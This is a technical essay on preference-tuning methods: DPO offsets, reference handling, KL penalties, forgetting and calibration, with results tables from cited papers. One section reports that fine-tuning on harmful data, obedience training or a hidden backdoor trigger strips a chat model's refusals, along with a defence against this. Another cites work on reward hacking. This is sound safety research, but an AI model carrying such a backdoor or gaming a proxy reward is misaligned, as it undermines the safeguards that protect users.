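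A label favouring B would add the same 5 nats to B's side, so the two labels imply different priors. If 75% of annotators prefer A, the offset moves the optimum by only 3 nats, and if they split evenly, it has no effect. An offset acts as a single edited prior only if its sign reverses when the label does.

A difference between two fixed scores has that property. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, set m to α·f(score of $y_w$ − score of $y_l$), where f is an increasing function and the scores come from a reward function or human ratings. If f leaves the difference unchanged, the optimum is

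$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\;\exp(\alpha\cdot\text{score}/\beta)\;\exp(r/\beta)$$

The middle factor can be treated as part of an edited prior or as part of the evidence, and the trained model is the same either way. When the scores equal the rewards behind the labels and α = 1, the evidence counts twice, which gives DPO's optimum at β/2. A nonlinear f violates the cycle condition when a prompt has three or more compared responses, because the offsets for two small gaps don't add up to the offset for their combined gap.

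Amini and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large towards positive film reviews and looked for the runs with the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence. Their method produced all of those runs with 5,000 and 10,000 preference pairs, and two-thirds of them with 7,500. Much of this advantage may come from extra information, because their method also used the scores, while DPO used only which response won.

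Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, gave the same score differences to two methods, one using them as offsets and the other as weights in front of the loss. They also proposed DPO-PoP, which needs no scores. An annotator looks at two preference pairs and says which preference is stronger, and the model's implied reward difference on the weaker pair becomes the offset for the stronger one. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B:

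| Method | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 11.7% |
| Score difference as a weight | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Score difference as an offset | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO-PoP, pairs matched at random | 62.4% | 14.2% |

The offset clearly beat the weight in the first column, which a reward model scored. On AlpacaEval, the difference is close to the margin of error. Editing the prior can therefore help where adding weight to the same evidence does little. In DPO-PoP, though, the edit keeps changing because the offset comes from a slowly updated copy of the model being trained.

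γ-PO, the method of Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, also takes its offsets from the current model. It gives larger offsets to pairs with a large implied reward difference and smaller ones to close pairs, whose labels are more likely to be noise. Averaged over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, adding these offsets to DPO raised scores by 1.1 to 6.2 points on four models, and the result beat β-DPO on three of them. The rule shifts the prior towards the label most strongly where training has already moved the model that way. It does much less for pairs on which the reference opposes the label.

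### Pairs the reference ranks wrongly

Such pairs are common, and ordinary training seldom corrects them. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most preference-tuned models did so on fewer than 60% of pairs. Tülu 2 DPO 7B ranked 42% of pairs correctly on a dataset with several votes per pair, or 53% with log-probabilities averaged over tokens. The researchers calculated from the votes and the reference's probabilities that the posterior would have ranked 99% and 97% correctly, respectively (medians over a range of β).

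They then trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic HH. When validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The training loss had fallen steadily, mostly because the model widened its margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

The arithmetic explains how both can happen. If the reference favours the rejected response by c nats, the model ranks the pair correctly only when Δ reaches c, which means that the loss on the pair must fall to

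$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

At β = 0.1, if the reference model favors the rejected response by 10 nats, the loss on that pair must fall from 0.69 to 0.31 before the trained model stops favoring that response. If the reference model favors it by 50 nats, the loss must fall to 0.007.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective is poorly suited to correcting rankings. On the Bayesian reading, some wrong rankings should survive. With labels split 75 to 25 and β = 0.1, the labels provide 11 nats of evidence, which can't overturn a prior that favors the wrong answer by more than that. But by their own calculation, the posterior would correct nearly all the pairs in that dataset. Most of the reference's wrong rankings seem to persist because training stops far short of the optimum, so their survival is weak evidence of how much trust in the reference β was meant to express.

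A wrong ranking can also reflect length rather than quality. A response's total probability falls with each added token, and preferred responses tend to be longer, so the reference may rank a preferred response lower just because it has more words.

### Treating a pessimistic reference as neutral

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call a pair pessimistic when $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ is below zero, meaning the reference gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. They measured $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ on the UltraFeedback training data with three references built from Llama-3-8B. Fewer pairs were pessimistic with stronger references, but about 45% still were with a reference already trained on preferences using SimPO. These figures use total log-probabilities, so they also depend on response length.

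Yuan and colleagues argue that DPO shrinks the gradient too early on pessimistic pairs, a problem they call premature satisfaction. In their example, β = 1, the reference's log-odds are −3 and the current model's are −1. The model still favours the rejected response by almost 3 to 1, but Δ is already 2, so the factor σ(−βΔ) that scales the gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. Their experiments used β = 0.01 or 0.1, which makes the effect much weaker. At β = 0.01, Δ has to reach 200 nats before the factor drops to 0.12.

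Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO, changes one term in the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[z-\max(0,\gamma_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

(They abbreviate it to HyPO, but it is unrelated to Song and colleagues' method of that name.) When the reference favours the preferred response or is neutral, the rule is the same as DPO. On a pessimistic pair, it replaces the reference's odds with even odds, which is equivalent to adding an offset of $-\beta\gamma_{\text{ref}}$.

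No single edited prior can reproduce the rule, because whether the reference counts depends on the label. In the running example, β = 1 and the reference gives A 10%. A label for A makes the pair pessimistic, so the reference drops out, while a label for B keeps the reference in full. If 75% of annotators prefer A, the optimum gives A 68%, compared with 25% under the ordinary posterior. If annotators split evenly, the optimum gives A 25%, while the ordinary posterior stays at 10%. These two optima imply prior odds for A of 0.72 and 0.33, so the effective prior depends on the votes.

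In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B from the same fine-tuned model with DPO and with the new rule, keeping all other settings equal. The share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly rose from 55.9% to 60.4%. Their main results add two further changes: a reference already trained with SimPO, and a uniform offset that adds 10 nats to the reference's log-odds on every pair. The win rates on AlpacaEval 2 separate the contributions:

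| Version, Llama-3-8B Base | Length-adjusted | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| Conditional rule only | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Rule and uniform offset | 29.3% | 27.1% |
| Rule and SimPO-trained reference | 33.2% | 32.5% |
| All three | 34.7% | 33.6% |

The conditional rule accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points gained in the length-adjusted score, and the better reference accounts for most of the rest. Across four models, the full version beat DPO by 3.8 to 10.4 points on this score, and Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2%. Much of that average may also come from the stronger reference. Running plain DPO with the same SimPO-trained reference would show how much the conditional rule adds. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the full version's averages were close to DPO's, but it scored up to 5 points lower on grade-school mathematics in three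 of the four settings.

The rule depends heavily on the labels being right. Suppose labels are correct 75% of the time, the reference ranks pairs correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Then a third of the labels on pessimistic pairs are wrong, compared with 18% on other pairs. The rule therefore removes the reference's influence where a wrong label is most likely. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may amplify severe label noise. The rule is easier to justify when there is a separate reason to doubt the reference, for example in situations unlike its training data.

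### Resetting the reference

Another approach replaces the whole reference partway through training. Developers train for a while, copy the current model, and penalise departure from the copy from then on. This looks like a new prior, but at the ideal optimum it is the old prior with more evidence. If each round of training reaches its optimum with the same reward and β, round k gives

$$\pi_k\;\propto\;\pi_{k-1}\,\exp(r/\beta)$$

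Substituting the same formula for $\pi_{k-1}$, then for $\pi_{k-2}$ and so on back to the original reference gives, after n rounds,

$$\pi_n\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp(n\,r/\beta)=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\Big(\frac{r}{\beta/n}\Big)$$

So n rounds at β, with n − 1 resets between them, have the same optimum as one run at β/n. In the running example at β = 1, each round applies the same filter again, and A reaches 75% after three rounds. If the coefficient varies by prompt, running n rounds is equivalent to dividing every β(x) by n, which leaves the ratios between prompts unchanged.

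In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested whether resets do anything that a lower β can't. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a large "gold" reward model to label the preference data and judge the results. The reward model used in training was trained only on those labels. The table gives win rates against human-written reference summaries. TR-DPO resets DPO's reference in the same way, and both GRPO versions use a KL penalty.

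| Model | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues tuned β separately for each GRPO version. With Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the resets. They also tried keeping the original reference and using β/i in round i, which gave each round the same ideal optimum as the corresponding round with resets. This schedule beat a constant β but did not match the resets. A run with resets at β = 0.3 and a run without them at β = 0.06 reached similar training rewards, roughly as the formula implies, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward.

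Their explanation is that after each reset, the gradient becomes large and the reward rises quickly. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, and the model settles in a flatter region where small changes to its weights reduce the reward only slightly. They also found that the reward model was more accurate on the responses produced there. The next round starts from that region, and its KL penalty keeps the model near it, whereas the β schedule keeps pulling the model back towards the original reference.

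To test this directly, they replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient. On a set of general instructions, this gave the highest win rate at all three sizes of Qwen2.5, including 59.2% at 3 billion parameters, against 52.8% for a fixed reference and 49.2% for resets. That supports the idea that flat regions help, but it also shows that resets don't always beat a fixed reference. The theoretical argument is less secure because it assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, and text is discrete.

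The form of the KL penalty may also have contributed. Ackermann and colleagues put the penalty in the loss, where GRPO's usual estimator gives the gradient of the forward KL, so the optimum is not the posterior. Resets and a lower β then have different optima. In the question about the sky, with a reward of 1 for A, two rounds at β = 0.1 with a reset between them would raise A from 60% to 99.7%, while one run at β = 0.05 would raise it to 98.1%. This could explain differences in how far the models moved, but it doesn't easily explain a higher gold reward at a similar training reward.

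Resets did little for DPO in these experiments. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid. Yet in Yuan and colleagues' instruction-following tests, TR-DPO beat DPO on all four models, by 1.4 to 7.5 points in length-adjusted win rate. Part of that gain may be the effect of a lower β, because TR-DPO's ideal optimum counts the evidence once per round. TR-DPO also moved further from the original reference in the comparison with ε-DPO, which raised a related concern.

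### Losses without a reference

Reference-free losses drop $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ from every pair. Their simplest form is −log σ(βz), which is DPO with a reference that gives any two responses even odds. SimPO, as Sun and colleagues present it, also divides each log-probability by the number of tokens |y| and subtracts an offset:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w|x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l|x)-m\Big)$$

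SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length. This gives each response its own coefficient, so SimPO generally has no posterior. If all responses have the same length and there is no offset, SimPO implies a uniform prior.

A literally uniform prior would put nearly all of its probability on gibberish. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. To make one good answer as probable as all the gibberish together, the evidence would have to favor it by about 1,150 nats. At β = 0.1, that requires a reward difference of 115, while a preference rate of 99.9% implies a difference of only about 7.

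Models trained with SimPO still write fluently, and in Yuan and colleagues' tests SimPO had a higher length-adjusted win rate than DPO on all four models. This is probably because training starts from a fine-tuned model and makes a limited number of small updates, so the starting weights and the length of training act as a prior even though the loss contains none. SimPO's results therefore show that a short run can succeed without an explicit reference term, but not that it can succeed without what the starting model has learned.

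Chen and colleagues tested the range between full reliance on the reference and none by multiplying its log-odds by a factor a:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[z-a\,\gamma_{\text{ref}}]\big)$$

The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,a}\exp(r/\beta)$, the same construction as the power prior from clinical trials. DPO has $a = 1$, and $a = 0$ removes the reference. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with nine values of $a$ from 0 to 2. When the reference had a strong influence, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. In models whose weights had moved further from the starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. They suggest that pushing the margin too far damages the ability to generate text, which a model acquires mainly in pretraining. Setting $a$ separately for each prompt would vary the reference's influence without changing how many times the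 evidence is counted.

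## Retention of pretraining knowledge

Preference training and reinforcement learning can make a model worse at things it could already do, such as answering factual questions. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or the alignment tax when alignment training is the cause. Tülu 2's drop in mathematics scores at low β was one example. The KL penalty applies to training prompts, while forgetting shows up on other prompts. This makes it difficult to preserve pretraining knowledge by raising β on the examples where it matters, even if the reference is a prior that contains that knowledge.

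### A penalty on training prompts

In the ideal posterior, training on one prompt doesn't change the answers to any other prompt. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so each update also changes its answers to prompts outside the training data.

A simple linear model shows what this means for β. Suppose the log-odds between two answers are a weighted sum of a prompt's features, and two training prompts have no features in common. If training shifts their log-odds by Δ₁ and Δ₂ with the smallest possible change in the weights, the log-odds on a third, held-out question shift by

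$$a_1\Delta_1+a_2\Delta_2$$

where a₁ and a₂ measure how much the held-out question's features overlap with those of each training prompt. Let the overlaps be 0.1 and 0.8, let the shift go against the right answer, and let the reference give that answer a probability of 90%. With a reward difference of 1 on each training prompt, each Δ is 1/β:

| β on first prompt | β on second prompt | Shift against the right answer | Probability of the right answer |
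|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.80 nats | 60% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.62 nats | 64% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.36 nats | 86% |

Raising β on the first prompt barely helps, however reliable the reference is there, because the overlap determines the benefit. If the first overlap were negative, training on the first prompt would partly offset the damage from the second, so raising β on the first would make forgetting worse.

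A guarantee against forgetting requires a limit on the KL divergence on the old prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that this divergence bounds the loss of reward on an earlier task. Pinsker's inequality gives a simple version of the bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward can fall by at most √(KL/2), where the KL covers the whole response. A divergence of 0.02 nats on old prompts can therefore lower accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, while at 2 nats the bound allows accuracy to fall all the way to zero. The usual GRPO penalty covers only the current task's prompts, so it prevents forgetting only when those prompts are close enough to the old ones.

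A more direct method is replay, which mixes old material into the new training data. Language models can generate approximate samples of their own pretraining text, so the original data isn't always necessary. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), limiting the KL divergence on replayed data prevented forgetting better than next-token training on the same data.

In Bayesian terms, a replay prompt has no reward, so its posterior equals the reference at every β above zero. Replay prompts would therefore be redundant in an ideal network. In a real network, training on other prompts changes the shared weights, and the β on a replay prompt determines how strongly those weights must preserve the old answer. A high β on a preference pair protects that answer only indirectly, to the extent that the pair overlaps with the replay prompt.

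### KL on the new task as a predictor of forgetting

Developers cannot measure KL on everything a model knows. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) looked for a substitute and found that KL on the new task's prompts predicts forgetting on other tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. For the language models, they measured forgetting on six benchmarks, including MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) and a programming test.

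One study compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on correct responses from an outside source. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. It improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the old benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial forgetting.

They then plotted forgetting against the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), on the new task's prompts. The usual penalty takes the two distributions in the opposite order. For a small image classifier, a quadratic curve fitted the points with an R² of 0.96, meaning that it explained 96% of the variation. For the language models, R² was 0.71. The classifier had learned to recognise clothing and label digits. Further training rewarded it for giving any digit of the correct parity (odd or even), while the researchers measured forgetting on the clothing. In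 the classifier, the reverse KL did almost as well as the forward KL, with an R² of 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached at most 0.58.

For the classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the perfectly accurate label distribution closest to the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from that distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the distribution the model learned seems to matter more than the algorithm. Because this result comes from an intervention, it is stronger evidence than a correlation alone.

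However, the KL differences between the language models came from the training method and settings such as the learning rate, not from β, so the experiments don't show that raising β reduces forgetting. With right-or-wrong rewards, there is reason to expect β to have little effect. As β approaches zero, the posterior becomes the reference restricted to correct responses, and moving further from the reference would not increase the reward. If the reference is right with probability p, the reverse KL of this limit is −ln p. For p = 25%, that is 1.386 nats, compared with 1.385 nats at β = 0.1.

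Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty converges to the fully correct policy closest to the starting model, under conditions that neural networks don't generally satisfy. Real runs can move further from the starting model than that policy, as the loss of diversity at equal rewards showed.

### A weaker correlation across tasks

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but their results weaken the evidence for a link between forgetting and KL. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, MMLU or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on the other tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU questions lowered its accuracy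 on the other tests by 38.5 points with supervised fine-tuning and raised it by 0.2 points with GRPO.

Chen and colleagues attribute GRPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning to training on the model's own current responses. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little forgetting when they generated new training responses from the model at the start of each pass. The KL penalty doesn't explain the difference, since GRPO had a similar balance of learning and forgetting with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0), except when Llama models learned instruction following.

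Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52 (R² = 0.27). The results for the two smaller models show why the correlation was so low. Each cell gives the loss of accuracy in points, then the KL. "Own responses" and "outside responses" both refer to supervised fine-tuning, the first on correct responses from the initial model and the second on those from a larger Llama model.

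| Model and method | Instruction following | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, own responses | 6.9 / 52.4 | 34.6 / 39.3 | 25.3 / 796.7 |
| Llama 1B, outside responses | 26.2 / 61.1 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 1.6 / 2.6 | 0.3 / 4.1 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, own responses | 3.0 / 25.0 | 14.0 / 3.0 | 19.5 / 896.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, outside responses | 6.2 / 47.8 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 29.5 / 846.6 |
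| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 0.6 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

These 18 results give the overall correlation of 0.52. Within each task the correlation is higher, at 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. KL values are far larger on Countdown than on the other tasks. Llama's KL reached 70.6 nats there under GRPO with no forgetting, while Qwen, trained on its own responses, lost 14 points on MMLU with a KL of 3 nats. Much of the gap between the two studies therefore seems to come from pooling tasks in which the same KL goes with very different amounts of forgetting. The two figures also measure different things, since the correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve.

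But there are only six results per task, and most of the correlation within a task comes from the contrast between GRPO and supervised fine-tuning. KL here distinguishes GRPO, which forgets less, from supervised fine-tuning, but it can't rank the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning by how much they forget. In four of the six comparisons between those two kinds, the model with the higher KL forgot less.

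Other work from 2026 is similarly mixed:

- *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on biomedical questions, with only six results per combination of model and task.
- *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) studied evolution strategies, which search for better weights by random perturbation. Higher KL accompanied more forgetting under that method, but not under GRPO. Evolution strategies moved the models several orders of magnitude further, so the relationship may be visible only over a wide range of KL.
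- In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models trained for safety went on to learn grade-school mathematics. Their safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL grew, and the larger models lost less.
- *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looked inside Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on the view that output KL does not fully predict forgetting. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's original internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning did.

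*GFT* (2026), which proposes a new fine-tuning method, uses average KL on the training data as its measure of forgetting and describes a high KL as a high alignment tax. Its benchmark results agree with the KL ranking: supervised fine-tuning lost accuracy on arithmetic word problems and science questions, while GRPO largely kept it. But alignment tax means lost performance, and given the negative correlations elsewhere, KL can't replace a performance test.

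A lower score doesn't always mean lost knowledge. After supervised fine-tuning on Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero. A drop to zero suggests the model had stopped giving ordinary answers, perhaps because it treated every request as a Countdown puzzle. Chen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a well-chosen prompt can recover abilities a model seems to have lost.

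### When varying β could protect knowledge

If forgetting depended only on average KL, varying β between examples would be counterproductive, because a uniform β earns the most reward for a given total KL. In the earlier example with two prompts, making β four times as high on the second prompt as on the first would raise the KL needed for the same reward gain from 2.5 to 3.9 nats, and so cause more forgetting.

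The case for a knowledge-protecting coefficient therefore depends on some nats doing more harm than others. Suppose each nat of divergence on prompt x causes h(x) units of forgetting, and the developer would give up κ units of reward to avoid one unit of forgetting. Then the best coefficient is

$$\beta(x)=\kappa\,h(x)$$

The differences between tasks in the table suggest that h(x) varies. A developer could estimate it by taking a small training step on a prompt and measuring how much worse the model does on held-out questions. Existing methods instead use the model's confidence, a token's position, or the subject area, which are easier to obtain.

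### Stronger penalties on confident tokens

The method most explicitly designed to protect knowledge is Archer, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, proposed for reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. It uses the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is low when the model is confident. In the researchers' samples, high-entropy tokens were mainly words that direct the reasoning, while most low-entropy tokens were related to facts or completed a word. Archer ranks the tokens in each response by entropy. The top 20% get β = 0 and the rest get β = 0.001. It also lets a single update change the top 20% more, by widening their clipping range from 0.2 to 0.5. (A token's rank depends partly on later tokens, so the exact results for token coefficients don't apply.)

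Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was higher than with GRPO at every model size:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Archer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.8% | 53.5% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 61.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 53.3% | 68.8% | 74.6% |

The GRPO runs used no KL penalty and a nearly uniform clipping range, so these gains combine two changes. A separate test varied only the penalty on low-entropy tokens. On LiveCodeBench v5, a programming benchmark, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 26.6% with a coefficient of 0, 29.4% with 0.001 and 26.2% with 0.005. Without the penalty, entropy fell quickly and the model began to repeat itself.

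These are better task scores, but Liu and colleagues did not test factual knowledge. The closest evidence of retention is the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. On the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 19 problems when given 64 attempts at each. It solved 17 after GRPO and 21 after Archer. GRPO may have slightly reduced the range of problems the model could solve, while Archer preserved it, but a difference of two problems is weak evidence, and it concerns problem-solving rather than factual knowledge.

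*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses almost the same rule as Archer, with a stronger KL penalty on low-entropy tokens, but its aim is to stop entropy from collapsing and keep the model exploring. Continued exploration would explain Archer's benchmark gains at least as well as the protection of knowledge would.

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, approach the same idea from the other side and weaken the penalty where the original model is uncertain. With H(s) for that model's entropy at position s, and H_max for the highest possible entropy, their coefficient is

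$$\beta(s)=\beta_0\left(\frac{H_{\max}-H(s)}{H_{\max}}\right)^{k}$$

The main experiment used β₀ = 5 and k = 150. With these values, the KL coefficient is 86% of its full value when entropy is 0.1% of the maximum, 22% at 1%, and practically zero at 10%.

An 85-million-parameter GPT-2 learned to add numbers of up to seven digits, then was trained on eight-digit addition with reinforcement learning. Most failures came from a few critical tokens where the model treated the number as shorter than it was, and where the original model had been unusually uncertain. The standard KL penalty kept pulling those tokens back towards their old probabilities, while the weighted penalty let the model correct them and reach higher accuracy. In a sweep over nine random seeds, the weighted penalty's advantage was slight for k between 10 and 500, with wide error margins.

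This experiment shows faster learning of a new skill, but Vassoyan and colleagues measured accuracy on the new addition problems and did not test what the model had forgotten. They acknowledge that the weighting doesn't deal with overconfidence, so where the original model is confidently wrong, the rule protects the error. A fact to which the model gives only a 40% probability may also be real knowledge, but this rule and Archer's would both leave it nearly unprotected.

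A constant β already protects confident tokens to some extent. With only two possible tokens, lowering one's probability from 99% to 90% adds 0.14 nats of KL divergence, while lowering it from 50% to 41% adds 0.016. The penalty for the same change in probability is therefore about nine times as large on the confident token. Any test of an entropy rule needs a uniform penalty as its baseline, because comparing it with no penalty would include this existing protection in the rule's measured effect.

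### Stronger constraints on the first tokens

A defence against harmful fine-tuning provides the clearest evidence that uneven constraints can preserve a model's existing behaviour. Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that aligned models differ from their base models mainly in the first few tokens of a response to a harmful request. When they made the unaligned Llama-2-7B begin its responses with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful responses fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the same early tokens most, and six gradient steps were enough to undo most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals.

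Their defence changes the supervised fine-tuning loss, with the aligned model as the reference. It multiplies each token's usual gradient by

$$2\,\sigma(-\beta_t\,u_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the token's log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was under the reference. The coefficient β_t is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. Once a token's log-probability has risen by 2 nats, the factor is 0.04 at β_t = 2 but 0.90 at β_t = 0.1.

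The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on several datasets and measured how often it then complied with 330 harmful instructions:

| Fine-tuning data | Before | Standard fine-tuning | Constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Training to be an obedient agent | 0% | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Hidden trigger, with trigger present | 1.7% | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |

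The constraint usually reduced performance only slightly. On dialogue summaries, Llama scored 50.1 with the constraint and 51.7 without it. On grade-school mathematics, its accuracy dropped from 41.7% to 37.4%, while Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's did not drop.

Unlike the entropy experiments, this one tested the behaviour that the constraint was meant to preserve. The results on ordinary datasets show that the protection extended to prompts quite unlike those in training. A plausible explanation is that responses on many topics begin in similar ways, so changes to the opening tokens spread easily from one prompt to another. Facts usually come later in a response and depend more on the topic, so the same rule may do little to preserve them. Refusal also differs from pretraining knowledge in that alignment training adds it. Qi and colleagues therefore show that a model can retain safety behaviour, but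 provide no direct evidence about whether it retains pretraining knowledge.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), a later defence, chooses which tokens to constrain by content instead of position. It compares an aligned model's confidence with its base model's on harmful questions, then during fine-tuning constrains the 50 tokens where the two differ most. This is a step towards measuring where a change would do harm, although the aim is again to preserve safety rather than knowledge.

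### Penalties by subject area

DeepSeek varied the KL penalty by subject when it trained one of its large open models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different strengths of KL regularisation, and that a weak penalty or none at all can improve performance in mathematics. A coefficient that depends only on the prompt's subject is the simplest design in Bayesian terms, because it keeps a separate posterior for each prompt.

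The finding concerns performance within each domain and doesn't imply that the reference model knows less about mathematics than about other subjects. A weaker penalty may suffice for mathematics because programs can check the answers. DeepSeek used a different method to avoid forgetting. It combined reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment in a single stage of reinforcement learning, so prompts from each area remain in the training data throughout, much as in replay.

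### A test at equal KL

The missing experiment would hold the average KL fixed and change only how training distributes it among examples. One run would use a single β and another a per-example rule. A third would shuffle the rule's coefficients among the examples to test whether it matters which example gets which value. Matching the average β would not ensure equal KL, so the researchers would tune each run until the measured KL on a common set of training prompts was the same. A fourth run could apply part of the penalty to replayed text while keeping the total KL on the training prompts equal to that of the other runs.

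The main outcome would be accuracy on factual questions that the reference model answered correctly and that are unrelated to the training data. Asking each question in several ways and measuring the probability of the correct answer would help distinguish lost facts from a changed style of response. The experiment should also measure performance on the new task, since a rule could reduce forgetting simply by making the model learn less.

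If average KL alone determines forgetting, all the runs without replay should show equal forgetting, and the single β should have the best score on the new task. If the rule causes less forgetting than both the single β and the shuffled version, it has picked out examples on which a nat of KL does more harm. If the shuffled version does as well as the rule, the benefit came from the spread of coefficients rather than from which examples received them.

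## Calibration of the trained model's answers

A model can keep every fact it learned in pretraining and still become too sure of its answers. Calibration is the agreement between the probability a model gives an answer and how often that answer is right. If a calibrated model gives 70% to each of a thousand answers, about 700 of them are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

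$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\,\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. An ECE of 0.20 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 20 percentage points on average.

Confidence usually means the probability a model gives to the answer's own tokens, such as the letter A on a multiple-choice test. It can also mean what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. A model can also be calibrated to people's preferences instead of facts, giving a response a probability of 75% against its rival when 75% of people prefer it. The posterior formula applies directly to answer probabilities and preferences, but only indirectly to stated confidence, which is text that training shapes like any other.

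### When the posterior stays calibrated

Take a large set of factual questions, each with two possible answers, A and B. The reference gives A 70% on all of them, and A is right on 70% of them. Annotators then supply labels. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that A is right become

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}+\log\frac{P(\text{labels}\,|\,A\text{ is right})}{P(\text{labels}\,|\,B\text{ is right})}$$

The posterior from preference training has the same form, with the reference's log-odds as the first term and the reward difference divided by β(x) as the second. If the reference is calibrated, the first terms agree, so the trained model stays calibrated when the second terms agree too:

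$$\frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{\beta(x)}=\log\frac{P(\text{labels}\,|\,A\text{ is right})}{P(\text{labels}\,|\,B\text{ is right})}$$

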